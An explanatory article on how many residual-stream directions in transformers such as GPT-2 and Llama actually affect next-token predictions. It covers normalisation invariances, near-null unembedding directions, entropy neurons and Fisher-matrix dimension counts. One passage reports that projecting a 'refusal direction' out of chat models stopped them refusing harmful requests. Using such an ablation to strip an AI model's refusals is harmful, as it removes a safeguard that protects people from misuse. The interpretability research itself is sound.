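# Effective dimensionality of transformer residual streams and the directions that leave outputs unchanged

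## What is the residual stream, and what would it mean for a direction not to matter?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The model keeps its working state for each piece in a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Moving the point in some directions changes the prediction a lot, while moving it in others hardly changes it. The effective dimensionality of the residual stream is an estimate of how many directions substantially affect the prediction.

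### From a token to a prediction

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (256,000 entries in Google's Gemma 2 2B). An embedding matrix has one row for each vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model, and a token's row is the starting value of the residual stream at its position. The residual stream for a text of ten tokens therefore consists of ten vectors, one at each position.

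The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out what a layer does as two additions. An attention block reads the vector at the current position and those at all earlier positions, computes a weight for each, and adds a weighted mixture of what it has read to the current vector. A feedforward block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then reads the vector at that one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back:

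x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Neither block overwrites the vector, so whatever an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless something cancels it. This description of a transformer comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The Bau Lab, a university research group, credits that paper in its course notes with introducing the idea of the residual stream.

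Before a block reads the vector, a normalisation step rescales it. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the d numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, adding the same amount to every coordinate doesn't change what a block reads. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to give the next-token probabilities.

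### Directions and coordinates

A direction in this space is a vector of length one that specifies how much each coordinate changes relative to the others when a point moves along it. A 768-dimensional space contains infinitely many directions, but at most 768 of them can be perpendicular to one another. A count of "directions that matter" includes only perpendicular directions.

Testing the 768 coordinates one at a time may not give the count, because a direction the model ignores may be a mixture of all of them, with no single coordinate that looks idle. The architecture gives the coordinates no special status. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out that every block reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and have the same function. When they tried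 this on a trained model with a suitably simplified normalisation, the loss barely moved from about 3.02. Some coordinates do stand out in trained models. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model of width 1,280, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached extreme values. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Models they trained with a different random rotation at every read and write performed essentially as well.

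### Interfering with an activation

An activation is the residual stream's value at one layer and position for one input. To test whether a direction matters, researchers change the activation along that direction, run the remaining layers, and see whether the output changes.

Perturbing an activation means adding a vector to it. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, write the result as x + αv, where x is the original activation, v is a direction and α is the length of the step. For scale, two activations from real text at layer 6 of GPT-2 small are about 82 units apart on average, and they use steps from 0 to 101.

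Projecting out a direction v means removing the activation's component along v, which leaves x − (x·v)v. Ferrando and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers found a "refusal direction" in chat models. When the researchers projected it out of every component's output, the models stopped refusing harmful requests.

Replacing an activation means copying in its value from another input. In an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, one runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores an activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the new one. If the model answers "Paris", the stored activation carried the location. One can also replace only the component along a single direction v by adding (p_A − p_B)v to the second activation, where p_A and p_B are the components of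 the first and second activations along v.

These operations can give different results for the same direction. If the activation has no component along v on a given input, projecting v out does nothing, yet a push along v might change the answer completely. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if it could steer the output but the activation's component along it is the same for the two inputs. They call a direction causally disconnected if that component differs between the inputs but has no effect downstream. Replacing the component along either kind of direction alone does not change the output.

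But replacement along an even mixture of the two can have a large effect. Suppose the two activations differ by 4 units along the disconnected direction and by nothing along the dormant one. Replacement along the mixture then moves the activation 2 units along each. The model ignores the disconnected half and responds to the dormant half, so it appears to store the information along the mixture. In one of their experiments, on the hidden activations of an MLP, replacing such a direction cut the gap between the two candidate answers' logits by 46.7%, whereas replacing the MLP's whole activation gave −8% on the same measure. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), however, reports that the residual-stream direction they presented as the sound case also has a larger effect than replacing the whole state.

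### How far a prediction has moved

The usual measure of change in the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token distribution and the perturbed one. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each token's original probability to its new one, weighted by the original probability and summed over the vocabulary.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a perturbation shifts them to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. It would be about 0.37 if the perturbation made both probabilities 0.5, and about 1.76 if it swapped them. The divergence is zero if and only if the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so exchanging the two distributions in the first example gives about 0.044 instead of 0.037.

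In that first example, "Paris" is still the most likely token, so someone who reads only the model's top answer would see no change. KL divergence is a stricter test. It compares the model's predictions before and after the perturbation, regardless of which token is correct, so even a perturbation that improves the prediction counts as a change.

### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers mostly assume that models represent properties of the text ("is in French", "mentions a dog") as directions, which they call features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to hold five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature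 was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing features this way, called superposition, causes interference, because reading one feature picks up a little of its neighbours. The interference can stay tolerable in high-dimensional spaces because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width. Besides overlap, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, require that a single decoder of a stated kind be able to recover each feature to within a stated error.

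The standard tool for recovering such features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned dictionary. Finding a direction in the dictionary doesn't show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, separately count the features that fire on some input and the features whose perturbation changes the output. Neither count gives the number of dimensions, because a model of width 768 might carry many thousands of features but cannot have more than 768 perpendicular directions that matter.

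### What a claim of "no effect" leaves open

Whether a direction matters can depend on how far one moves along it. Sarkar and Deka define a direction as causally inert if the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, gives zero when applied to it. This definition covers only vanishingly small steps at one input. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes regions inside which small changes hardly affect the output, with high sensitivity at the boundaries. A derivative at the centre of such a region does not show where the boundary is. From here on, a direction is inert if moving any distance along it leaves the output exactly unchanged, and insensitive if a step of some stated size keeps the change in output below some threshold.

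The number of directions changed at once also matters, because directions that are each negligible alone can have a noticeable effect together. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives an example from interventions about an eighth of the way through the layers. Halving the activation's components along thousands of directions at once produced a KL divergence of 0.047, indistinguishable from the effect of completely randomising about four directions close to the prediction.

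A direction may also affect the output on some inputs but not others. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one input at a time, near activations from which the model already predicts well. Sarkar and Deka average over a body of text. Both approaches are legitimate, but they measure different things. An average of this kind leaves out a direction only if it has no effect on any input, so it can include far more directions than matter for any single input.

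A claim that a direction doesn't matter must also specify which output stays the same. KL divergence at one position measures only the change in the next-token prediction there. Attention at later positions also reads the altered vector, so a change that leaves this prediction alone may still affect later text. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* states that its single-pass measurements do not capture long-run behaviour. Other papers measure changes inside the model. For example, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) uses the distance between the original and perturbed activations, on the grounds that plots of KL divergence tend to obscure regions of low sensitivity.

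The last items on the list are layer and position. A perturbation after the last layer passes through only the final normalisation and the unembedding, while one near the start passes through almost the whole network, which may amplify or damp it. Even studies of a single small model differ on these points. Lee and Heimersheim's work followed an interim report by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, but the two use different set-ups. All three studies below use GPT-2 small, with layers numbered from 0.

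| Study | Where the perturbation goes | Text | Main measure of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim and Mendel | layer 1, last position only | 10-token sequences | KL divergence, or distance between late activations |
| Lee and Heimersheim | mostly layer 6, every position | 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, averaged | KL divergence, or distance at layer 11 |
| *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* | layer 1, last position only | 10-token sequences | distance between activations |

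### Why anyone wants the number

Knowing how many directions matter helps researchers decide how much of the space to search for features. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that layers write some features into small subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. If most of what the model uses is in such subspaces, a method that treats all 768 of GPT-2's dimensions alike will waste much of its effort on directions the model doesn't use.

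Steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change what a model writes, depends more directly on which directions matter. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which subtracting a sentiment direction produced text of the opposite sentiment. A push along an insensitive direction would have little effect, as would a push too small to leave a region where the output stays flat. The 2025 post *Activation plateaus* therefore lists steering among the methods that such regions may affect. Insensitive directions are also useful for compression. Mudarisov and colleagues use their measurements to decide how many dimensions each layer of a compressed model should keep.

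The remaining reason concerns what we can learn about a model from its outputs. If different activations lead to the same next-token distribution, an observer who sees only that distribution cannot tell them apart. The model may hold information that never affects its predictions, or that affects them only some sentences later. Examining the activations does not by itself show which information the model uses. A classifier may predict a property from them with high accuracy, but that is not evidence that the model uses the property.

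So any count has to be made for a particular model, layer and body of text. The two things to measure are how many perpendicular directions affect the next-token distribution, and how far an activation can move along all the others at once before the prediction changes.

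## Which directions leave the output exactly unchanged?

A direction is inert if a step of any length along it leaves the output unchanged. Inert directions can be derived from the arithmetic of the architecture, without running an experiment or choosing a threshold. GPT-2 has one at every layer, but the architecture of Llama-type models does not guarantee any.

### What LayerNorm erases

For an activation x with d coordinates, LayerNorm computes

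LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β

Here m is the mean of the coordinates, v is their variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication. The table applies this formula and RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, to a three-coordinate vector, with γ set to 1 and β and ε set to 0.

| Activation | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
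|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 6) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) |
| (11, 12, 16), with 10 added to each coordinate | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) | (0.83, 0.91, 1.21) |
| (2, 4, 12), with each coordinate doubled | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) |

LayerNorm gives the same result in all three rows. Its output always has a mean of zero and a fixed length, so in three dimensions every possible output lies on one circle and can be described by a single angle.

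Adding the same amount to every coordinate moves the activation along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1) divided by its length, and leaves the output unchanged. Suppose we add 10 to every coordinate of an activation at layer 5 of GPT-2. The extra 10 stays in the residual stream, but LayerNorm removes it before each block in that layer and every later one, so the blocks receive the same inputs and add the same vectors as before. The final LayerNorm removes it before the unembedding. Attention at later positions also uses normalised vectors, so later text stays the same too. Apart from rounding error, this holds for every input, every layer and a shift of any size.

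Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, also note that whatever an MLP's weights write along the all-ones direction has no effect on the model's calculations, and they subtract that part before analyzing a model. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, does the same for the Pythia models, which also use LayerNorm, leaving 511 of 512 directions in the smallest and 4,095 of 4,096 in the largest. Xu keeps every direction for Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, which use RMSNorm, so a result about GPT-2's all-ones direction doesn't carry over to them.

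### Rescaling the activation

The last row of the table shows another invariance, which both kinds of normalisation share. If we double the activation after the last layer, the final normalisation divides by a number twice as large, and the logits stay the same. The constant ε makes this slightly inexact. With ε at 0.00001, doubling (1, 2, 6) changes the LayerNorm result by less than one part in a million.

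Unlike the all-ones direction, this one is the direction of the activation itself, so it differs for each input. An activation can grow along it without limit and leave the output unchanged, but shrinking it past zero flips the sign of every coordinate and changes the prediction.

LayerNorm's division makes the derivative of the output along the activation practically zero. Researchers had suspected that these vanishing derivatives were a major source of error in attribution patching, a method that uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to work with a constant in place of the division and found that the method's estimates did not improve.

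Rescaling the activation at an earlier layer does change the output. The next block normalises its input, so it adds the same vector as before, but to a rescaled activation. Suppose the activation is (1, 2, 6) and the block adds (3, 0, −3). The sum is (4, 2, 3), and its first coordinate is the largest. If we double the activation beforehand, the block still adds (3, 0, −3), and the sum is (5, 4, 9), with the third coordinate largest. No rescaling turns one sum into the other, so the final normalisation cannot undo the change. A very large factor makes everything the later layers add negligible, so the prediction is close to what the model would produce if it applied the final normalisation directly to the activation.

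### Shifting every logit

Adding the same constant c to every logit also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and their sum by e^c. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 7 and 5.

The invariant direction in this case lies in the space of logits, which has 50,257 dimensions in GPT-2. It would give an inert direction in the residual stream only if some change to the stream raised all the logits by the same amount, which the architecture does not guarantee. Some changes come close, so Stolfo et al. and Xu subtract the part of the logit change that all logits share before they measure how strongly the unembedding responds to a direction.

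### Rotating the whole space

The rotation symmetry that Elhage and colleagues tested has 294,528 degrees of freedom in a 768-dimensional space, but none of them corresponds to a direction the model doesn't use.

The symmetry requires changing the weights along with the activation. Suppose a stream holds two numbers, (3, 4), and a block reads it with the weights (1, 0). The block gets 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. A quarter turn takes the activation to (−4, 3) and the weights to (0, 1), and the block again gets 3. If we turn only the activation, the block gets −4. A perturbation experiment likewise changes the activation but not the weights. Rotating the whole model changes which directions are sensitive, but not how many there are.

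GPT-2 has only part of this symmetry, because LayerNorm treats the all-ones direction differently from the others and γ scales each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues trained models using a normalisation with neither feature, and these models performed as well as their LayerNorm baseline.

### The near-null space of the unembedding

The unembedding is unlikely to add more inert directions. It has one row for each vocabulary token, and apart from a constant, a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised activation. A step leaves every logit unchanged only if it is perpendicular to every row. In three dimensions, one row leaves a plane of such steps, two rows leave a line, and three rows leave none unless they lie in a plane. GPT-2 has 50,257 rows in 768 dimensions, and the matrix has a null space only if all of them lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. There is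 no reason to expect training to produce this, apart from the direction LayerNorm has already removed.

Some directions can leave the logits almost unchanged. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix finds d perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which is how far the logits move when the normalised activation moves one unit along that direction. In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values drop sharply towards zero around the 755th of 768. They call the space spanned by the last dozen or so directions an effective null space. One of these is presumably the all-ones direction, since they centre the weights first.

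Dropout may partly explain this. During training, it sets randomly chosen values to zero so that the model learns to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The singular values were generally lower in the version with dropout, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a single pair of models.

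*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* shows that a step moves the logits by at most its length times the largest singular value among the directions it uses. This bound grows with the step's length, so a long enough step along a near-null direction can still move the logits a good deal. The bound also leaves out the final normalisation, through which even an exact null direction of the unembedding could affect the prediction.

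For example, a model could have a vocabulary of two tokens whose logits are the first two coordinates of the activation after RMSNorm. The unembedding gives the third coordinate zero weight. An activation of (3, 1, 0) becomes (1.64, 0.55, 0), which gives the first token a probability of 0.75. If we add 5 to the third coordinate, RMSNorm divides the activation by a larger number and produces (0.88, 0.29, 1.46). The first token's probability falls to 0.64, though it is still the more likely token.

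### Entropy neurons

Trained models use this mechanism. Each neuron in an MLP has a number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to that number. Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 add unusually long vectors that hardly change the logits relative to one another. Training penalises large weights, so it would tend to shrink these vectors if they did nothing useful. Gurnee and colleagues named these neurons entropy neurons in 2024 because changing their activations changes the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible next tokens.

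Stolfo and colleagues identified six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small that write almost entirely into the effective null space. They held one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the absolute change in the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They then repeated the measurement with LayerNorm's divisor frozen at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. Freezing the divisor removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons over 25,600 tokens of web text.

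About 80% of the effect passed through the normalisation in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The type of normalisation doesn't explain the gap, because Llama 2 uses RMSNorm and GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. Stolfo and colleagues suspect other differences in architecture and training but did not test them. In Llama 2 7B, holding these neurons at their average values changed the entropy but seldom the most likely token.

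The effect on confidence can be large. GPT-2 small becomes very confident about the next token when a text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues built sequences of 100 tokens repeated once, and kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average for the first half. Entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the drop was at most 20%. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that these tests cover only exact repetition, which leaves open whether the neurons do the same when a retrieved document conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studies them in conflicts of that kind.

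Baroni and colleagues' modified models provide a more direct test. If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should stop working once the divisor is constant. In the original GPT-2 medium, holding any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average raised the loss. This effect disappeared in the version without the division. It also weakened in a control model fine-tuned with the division intact, so fine-tuning alone accounts for some of the change. The modified model was more confident overall, with an average entropy of 2.53 against 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues think losing the entropy neurons' effect is probably only part of the reason.

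Some evidence suggests that these neurons also persist through later training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with post-trained versions, such as instruction-tuned ones, and found largely the same entropy neurons in both. Some sparse autoencoder features also capture the near-null space. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and measured how strongly each feature reads from the unembedding's last ten singular directions. The score was below 0.2 for 99.6% of the features, but a few aligned more closely.

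### Small logit changes, large prediction changes

Xu found that near-null directions can also affect the prediction without changing the normalisation's divisor. The experiment used ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters. For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu took the final activation's component in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, and replaced it with that component's average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions. Xu held the divisor fixed in the main comparison.

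The near-null changes moved the logits less than the random ones did, as their singular values imply, but the average KL divergence and average change in loss they caused were several times larger. According to Xu, this happens because the size of a logit change counts every token in the vocabulary equally, whereas the prediction depends mainly on the few likely tokens.

Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 0.5 each. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.005. The same change to the logits of two tokens with probabilities of one in a million produces about 0.00000001. Xu found that the two most likely tokens tend to differ along the near-null directions much more than two random tokens do, so a small step along those directions can change which of the two is more likely.

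The near-null change caused a larger KL divergence than the random ones in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. Xu also cites earlier work in which removing such directions at the last layer had little effect on top-token rankings or task accuracy, which are coarser measures than KL divergence. On Xu's own documents, however, one such removal from Llama 3.1 8B changed the top token more often than random removals of equal length did. The study is a single-author preprint. It covers only the final activation, so it does not show whether earlier layers behave the same way.

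The size of the near-null space depends partly on how small an effect a researcher treats as zero. GPT-2's singular values have a visible drop, but in Xu's models they decline smoothly into the bottom 5%. For models of width 4,096, Stolfo and colleagues count the last 40 directions, while Xu counts the last 205. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) also counts 205, and reports that middle layers use those directions to retrieve information from earlier text. At most two directions leave the output exactly unchanged: the all-ones direction in models with LayerNorm and, at the last layer only, the activation's own direction.

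## How does KL divergence become a count of dimensions?

The architecture makes at most two directions exactly inert, so a count of the directions that matter depends on how strongly the output responds to the others. For small perturbations, the d × d sensitivity matrix K, which many papers call the pullback Fisher matrix, gives the response in every direction. Its eigenvalues measure how sensitive the prediction is along d perpendicular directions. The usual counts of dimensions reduce those eigenvalues to a single number in different ways.

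### From a small step to a KL divergence

Let x be the activation at one layer and position, z the logits that the model goes on to compute there, and p the next-token probabilities. A perturbation δ changes the logits by some vector Δz. Softmax then multiplies each token's probability by e^(Δzᵢ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Putting these new probabilities into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact expression:

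KL = ln(Σ pᵢ e^(Δzᵢ)) − Σ pᵢ Δzᵢ

The second sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Call it m. When the changes are small, the first term is approximately m plus half the weighted variance of the changes. The two m's cancel, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ Σ pᵢ (Δzᵢ − m)²

So the KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes. In the earlier example, with "cup" and "glass" at probability 0.5 each, one logit rose by 0.1 and the other fell by 0.1. The variance is 0.01, and half of that is 0.005, the figure given there.

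In matrix form, the variance is ΔzᵀFΔz, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. The matrix diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has the product pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j.

It remains to express Δz in terms of δ. The Jacobian J has one row per vocabulary token and one column per coordinate of the activation, and for a small step Δz ≈ Jδ. Substituting this gives

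KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀF(Jδ) = ½ δᵀKδ, with K = JᵀFJ

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula in a slightly different way and shows that its error shrinks with the cube of the step's length. Halving a small step therefore divides the divergence by about four and the error by about eight.

K is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and none of its eigenvalues are negative. A step of length α along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ gives a divergence of ½α²λ. If a step combines several eigenvectors, their contributions add.

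### Why there is no first-order term

The formula has no term proportional to δ because the divergence has zero slope at δ = 0. The divergence is zero there and can never be negative, so that point is a minimum. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) gives a short algebraic proof. The slope at δ = 0 equals minus the sum of the slopes of all the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

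Unlike KL divergence, cross-entropy against the true token, the usual training loss, generally has a linear term when the logits change slightly. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" 0.1, and the next word is "Paris". Raising the logit of "Paris" by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.0096, and reducing it by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0105. The KL divergence is about 0.00045 in both cases. Nearly all of the change in loss comes from the linear term, whose size depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the truth (here 0.1 for each token). This term is zero for every perturbation only if the model is certain of the right answer.

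K therefore predicts how far the prediction moves, and says little about whether the loss gets better or worse.

### Confidence makes K smaller

With two tokens at probabilities p and 1 − p, the variance of the logit changes is p(1 − p) times the square of the change in the gap between the two logits. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If a perturbation changes the gap by 0.1, the divergence is 0.00125 at p = 0.5 and 0.00005 at p = 0.99. The divergence can differ this much even if the perturbation travelled through the network in the same way, because a confident prediction changes less in response to a small change in the logits.

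F also limits how many directions can affect the output. If only n tokens have nonzero probability, F has at most n − 1 positive eigenvalues, and K cannot have more positive eigenvalues than F. When "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible tokens, one direction in the activation controls their relative probability, and to this order of approximation no other direction has any effect. In practice the other tokens have small but nonzero probabilities, so the limit is only approximate.

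The choice of text therefore matters. Wang and colleagues kept only positions where the model's three most likely next tokens were all forms of the verbs they were studying and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. That was sensible for steering verb endings, but I expect it to give lower counts than ordinary text.

### Three ways to count

All three rules below start from the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of K.

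The effective rank depends on each eigenvalue's share of the total, sᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ. It is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ). The participation ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ². Both equal n when n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and neither changes when every eigenvalue is multiplied by the same positive constant.

A threshold count depends on scale because it requires a step length α and a divergence threshold τ. It counts the eigenvalues λ for which ½α²λ is greater than τ.

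Suppose that K has 768 eigenvalues, as it would in GPT-2 small. Four of them are 100, 25, 4 and 1, and the other 764 are all 0.01. A step of length 0.1 along each of the four directions with the largest eigenvalues gives divergences of 0.5, 0.125, 0.02 and 0.005 respectively, while the same step along any one of the other 764 gives 0.00005.

| Counting rule | Directions |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.8 |
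| Effective rank | 3.4 |
| Step of 0.1 gives KL above 0.001 | 4 |
| Step of 0.1 gives KL above 0.00001 | 768 |

The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the weak directions barely affect it. Removing them would lower it from 1.8 to 1.6. They affect the effective rank more, because the 764 weak eigenvalues together make up 5.6% of the total. Removing them would lower the effective rank from 3.4 to 1.9. The same difference appears in real spectra. Wang and colleagues' median effective ranks for four layers of GPT-2 small range from 18 to 131, while the participation ratios range from about 6 to 34.

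These numbers don't cover changing many weak directions together. If we move 0.1 along each of the 764 weak directions at once, the divergence is 764 × 0.00005, or about 0.038. That is almost twice the effect of the third-strongest direction alone, but the combined step is also much longer, about 2.8 units. If we hold the total length to 0.1, any step within the weak directions gives 0.00005 again. So whether the weak directions are negligible depends on whether we limit the step along each direction or the length of the whole step.

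Some papers use other rules. Mudarisov and colleagues keep just enough of the largest eigenvalues that the rest sum to no more than a chosen fraction of the total. In the example, a fraction of 10% keeps 2 directions, 5% keeps 80 and 1% keeps 631. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, replaces the sharp threshold with a soft count, Σ λ/(λ + c), in which an eigenvalue much larger than the cutoff c counts as nearly one direction and a much smaller one as nearly none. A cutoff of 0.2 corresponds to the threshold of 0.001 in the table, but the soft count is about 40 rather than 4 because each of the 764 weak directions adds about 0.05.

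The example is deliberately awkward, with a few strong directions and a long, flat tail. If 50 eigenvalues were equal and the rest were zero, the participation ratio and the effective rank would both be 50. When the rules disagree as much as they do here, we can learn about the tail from the disagreement.

### Estimating K without building it

For a width of 4,096, K has only about 17 million entries. The difficulty is J, which has about 400 million for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and has to be recomputed for every input.

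Researchers avoid this by multiplying K by one vector at a time. Starting from a direction v, they

1. compute u = Jv, the rate at which the logits change along v, with a Jacobian-vector product (a forward pass that carries derivatives along with it);
2. compute w = Fu, by subtracting from u its probability-weighted average and multiplying each entry by that token's probability;
3. compute Jᵀw with an ordinary backward pass, which gives Kv.

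Neither J nor F is stored. For 8-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues replace the first step with two forward passes, one with the activation shifted slightly forward along v and one with it shifted slightly back, and they keep only the 1,000 most likely tokens.

Such products are enough to estimate the participation ratio. For a vector ξ of random plus and minus ones, ξᵀKξ averages to the sum of K's eigenvalues, and the squared length of Kξ averages to the sum of their squares. Mudarisov and colleagues estimate both sums from the same random vectors. They used 32 text examples per model and dataset, and the measurements took between about 0.8 GPU-hours (for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model) and about 6 (for Gemma 2 9B).

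Computing the effective rank requires the eigenvalues. Repeated multiplication by K recovers the largest ones well, but recovering a long tail takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues retain 50 directions for their 8-billion-parameter models, so their counts for those models cannot exceed 50, whatever the full spectrum looks like. They argue that 50 directions capture essentially everything because the effective ranks they find are in single digits, but this is partly circular, since they computed those ranks from the retained directions. In the 768-eigenvalue example, retaining only the top 50 would reduce the effective rank from 3.4 to 2.0, and the loss could not be detected from the retained eigenvalues.

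### Averaging over inputs

K is specific to one input. To describe a layer in general, one can either compute a count for each input and report the median, or average the matrices across inputs and count once. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose that K has a single non-zero eigenvalue of 1 on each of 100 inputs, and that the 100 corresponding directions are perpendicular to each other. The participation ratio is 1 for each input, but the matrix averaged over all the inputs has 100 eigenvalues of 0.01 and a participation ratio of 100. If all the inputs shared one direction, the averaged matrix would also have a participation ratio of 1.

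Real models seem to be between these extremes. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the sensitive subspace is small in each context but varies from one context to another. An averaged matrix should therefore have a higher count than the matrix for a typical single input.

Averaging also weights the inputs unequally. Because F is larger for uncertain predictions, a 50/50 prediction between two options counts about 25 times as much as a prediction made with 99% confidence, other things being equal. Dividing each matrix by the sum of its eigenvalues before averaging would weight the inputs more evenly, but the result would measure something slightly different.

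### The set of activations that keep the loss low

Mudarisov and colleagues derive K from the training loss. They fix a trained model, take a candidate activation at some layer, run the remaining layers on it, and compute the KL divergence from a target distribution q to the resulting prediction. This makes the final loss a function of the activation. They then examine the shape of the set of low-loss activations near one that the model actually produces.

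Their main theorem is that the curvature of this function is K plus a remainder of at most M√(2ε), where ε is the loss at the starting activation and M bounds how sharply the rest of the network bends there. If q is the model's own prediction, ε is zero, so the remainder and the slope both vanish, leaving ½δᵀKδ.

The low-loss set is then approximately an ellipsoid, narrow along strong directions and wide along weak ones. With the eigenvalues from the example, the divergence reaches 0.001 when an activation moves 0.0045 along the strongest direction or 0.45 along a weak one.

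The theorem is less helpful when q is the true next token. Mudarisov and colleagues describe K as the dominant part of the curvature when the loss is low, because the bound on the remainder is then small. But with two tokens, K and the remainder both shrink in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong token, so making the model more confident does not by itself make K dominate. They also state that K is not a complete approximation for this loss, because the linear term may be large.

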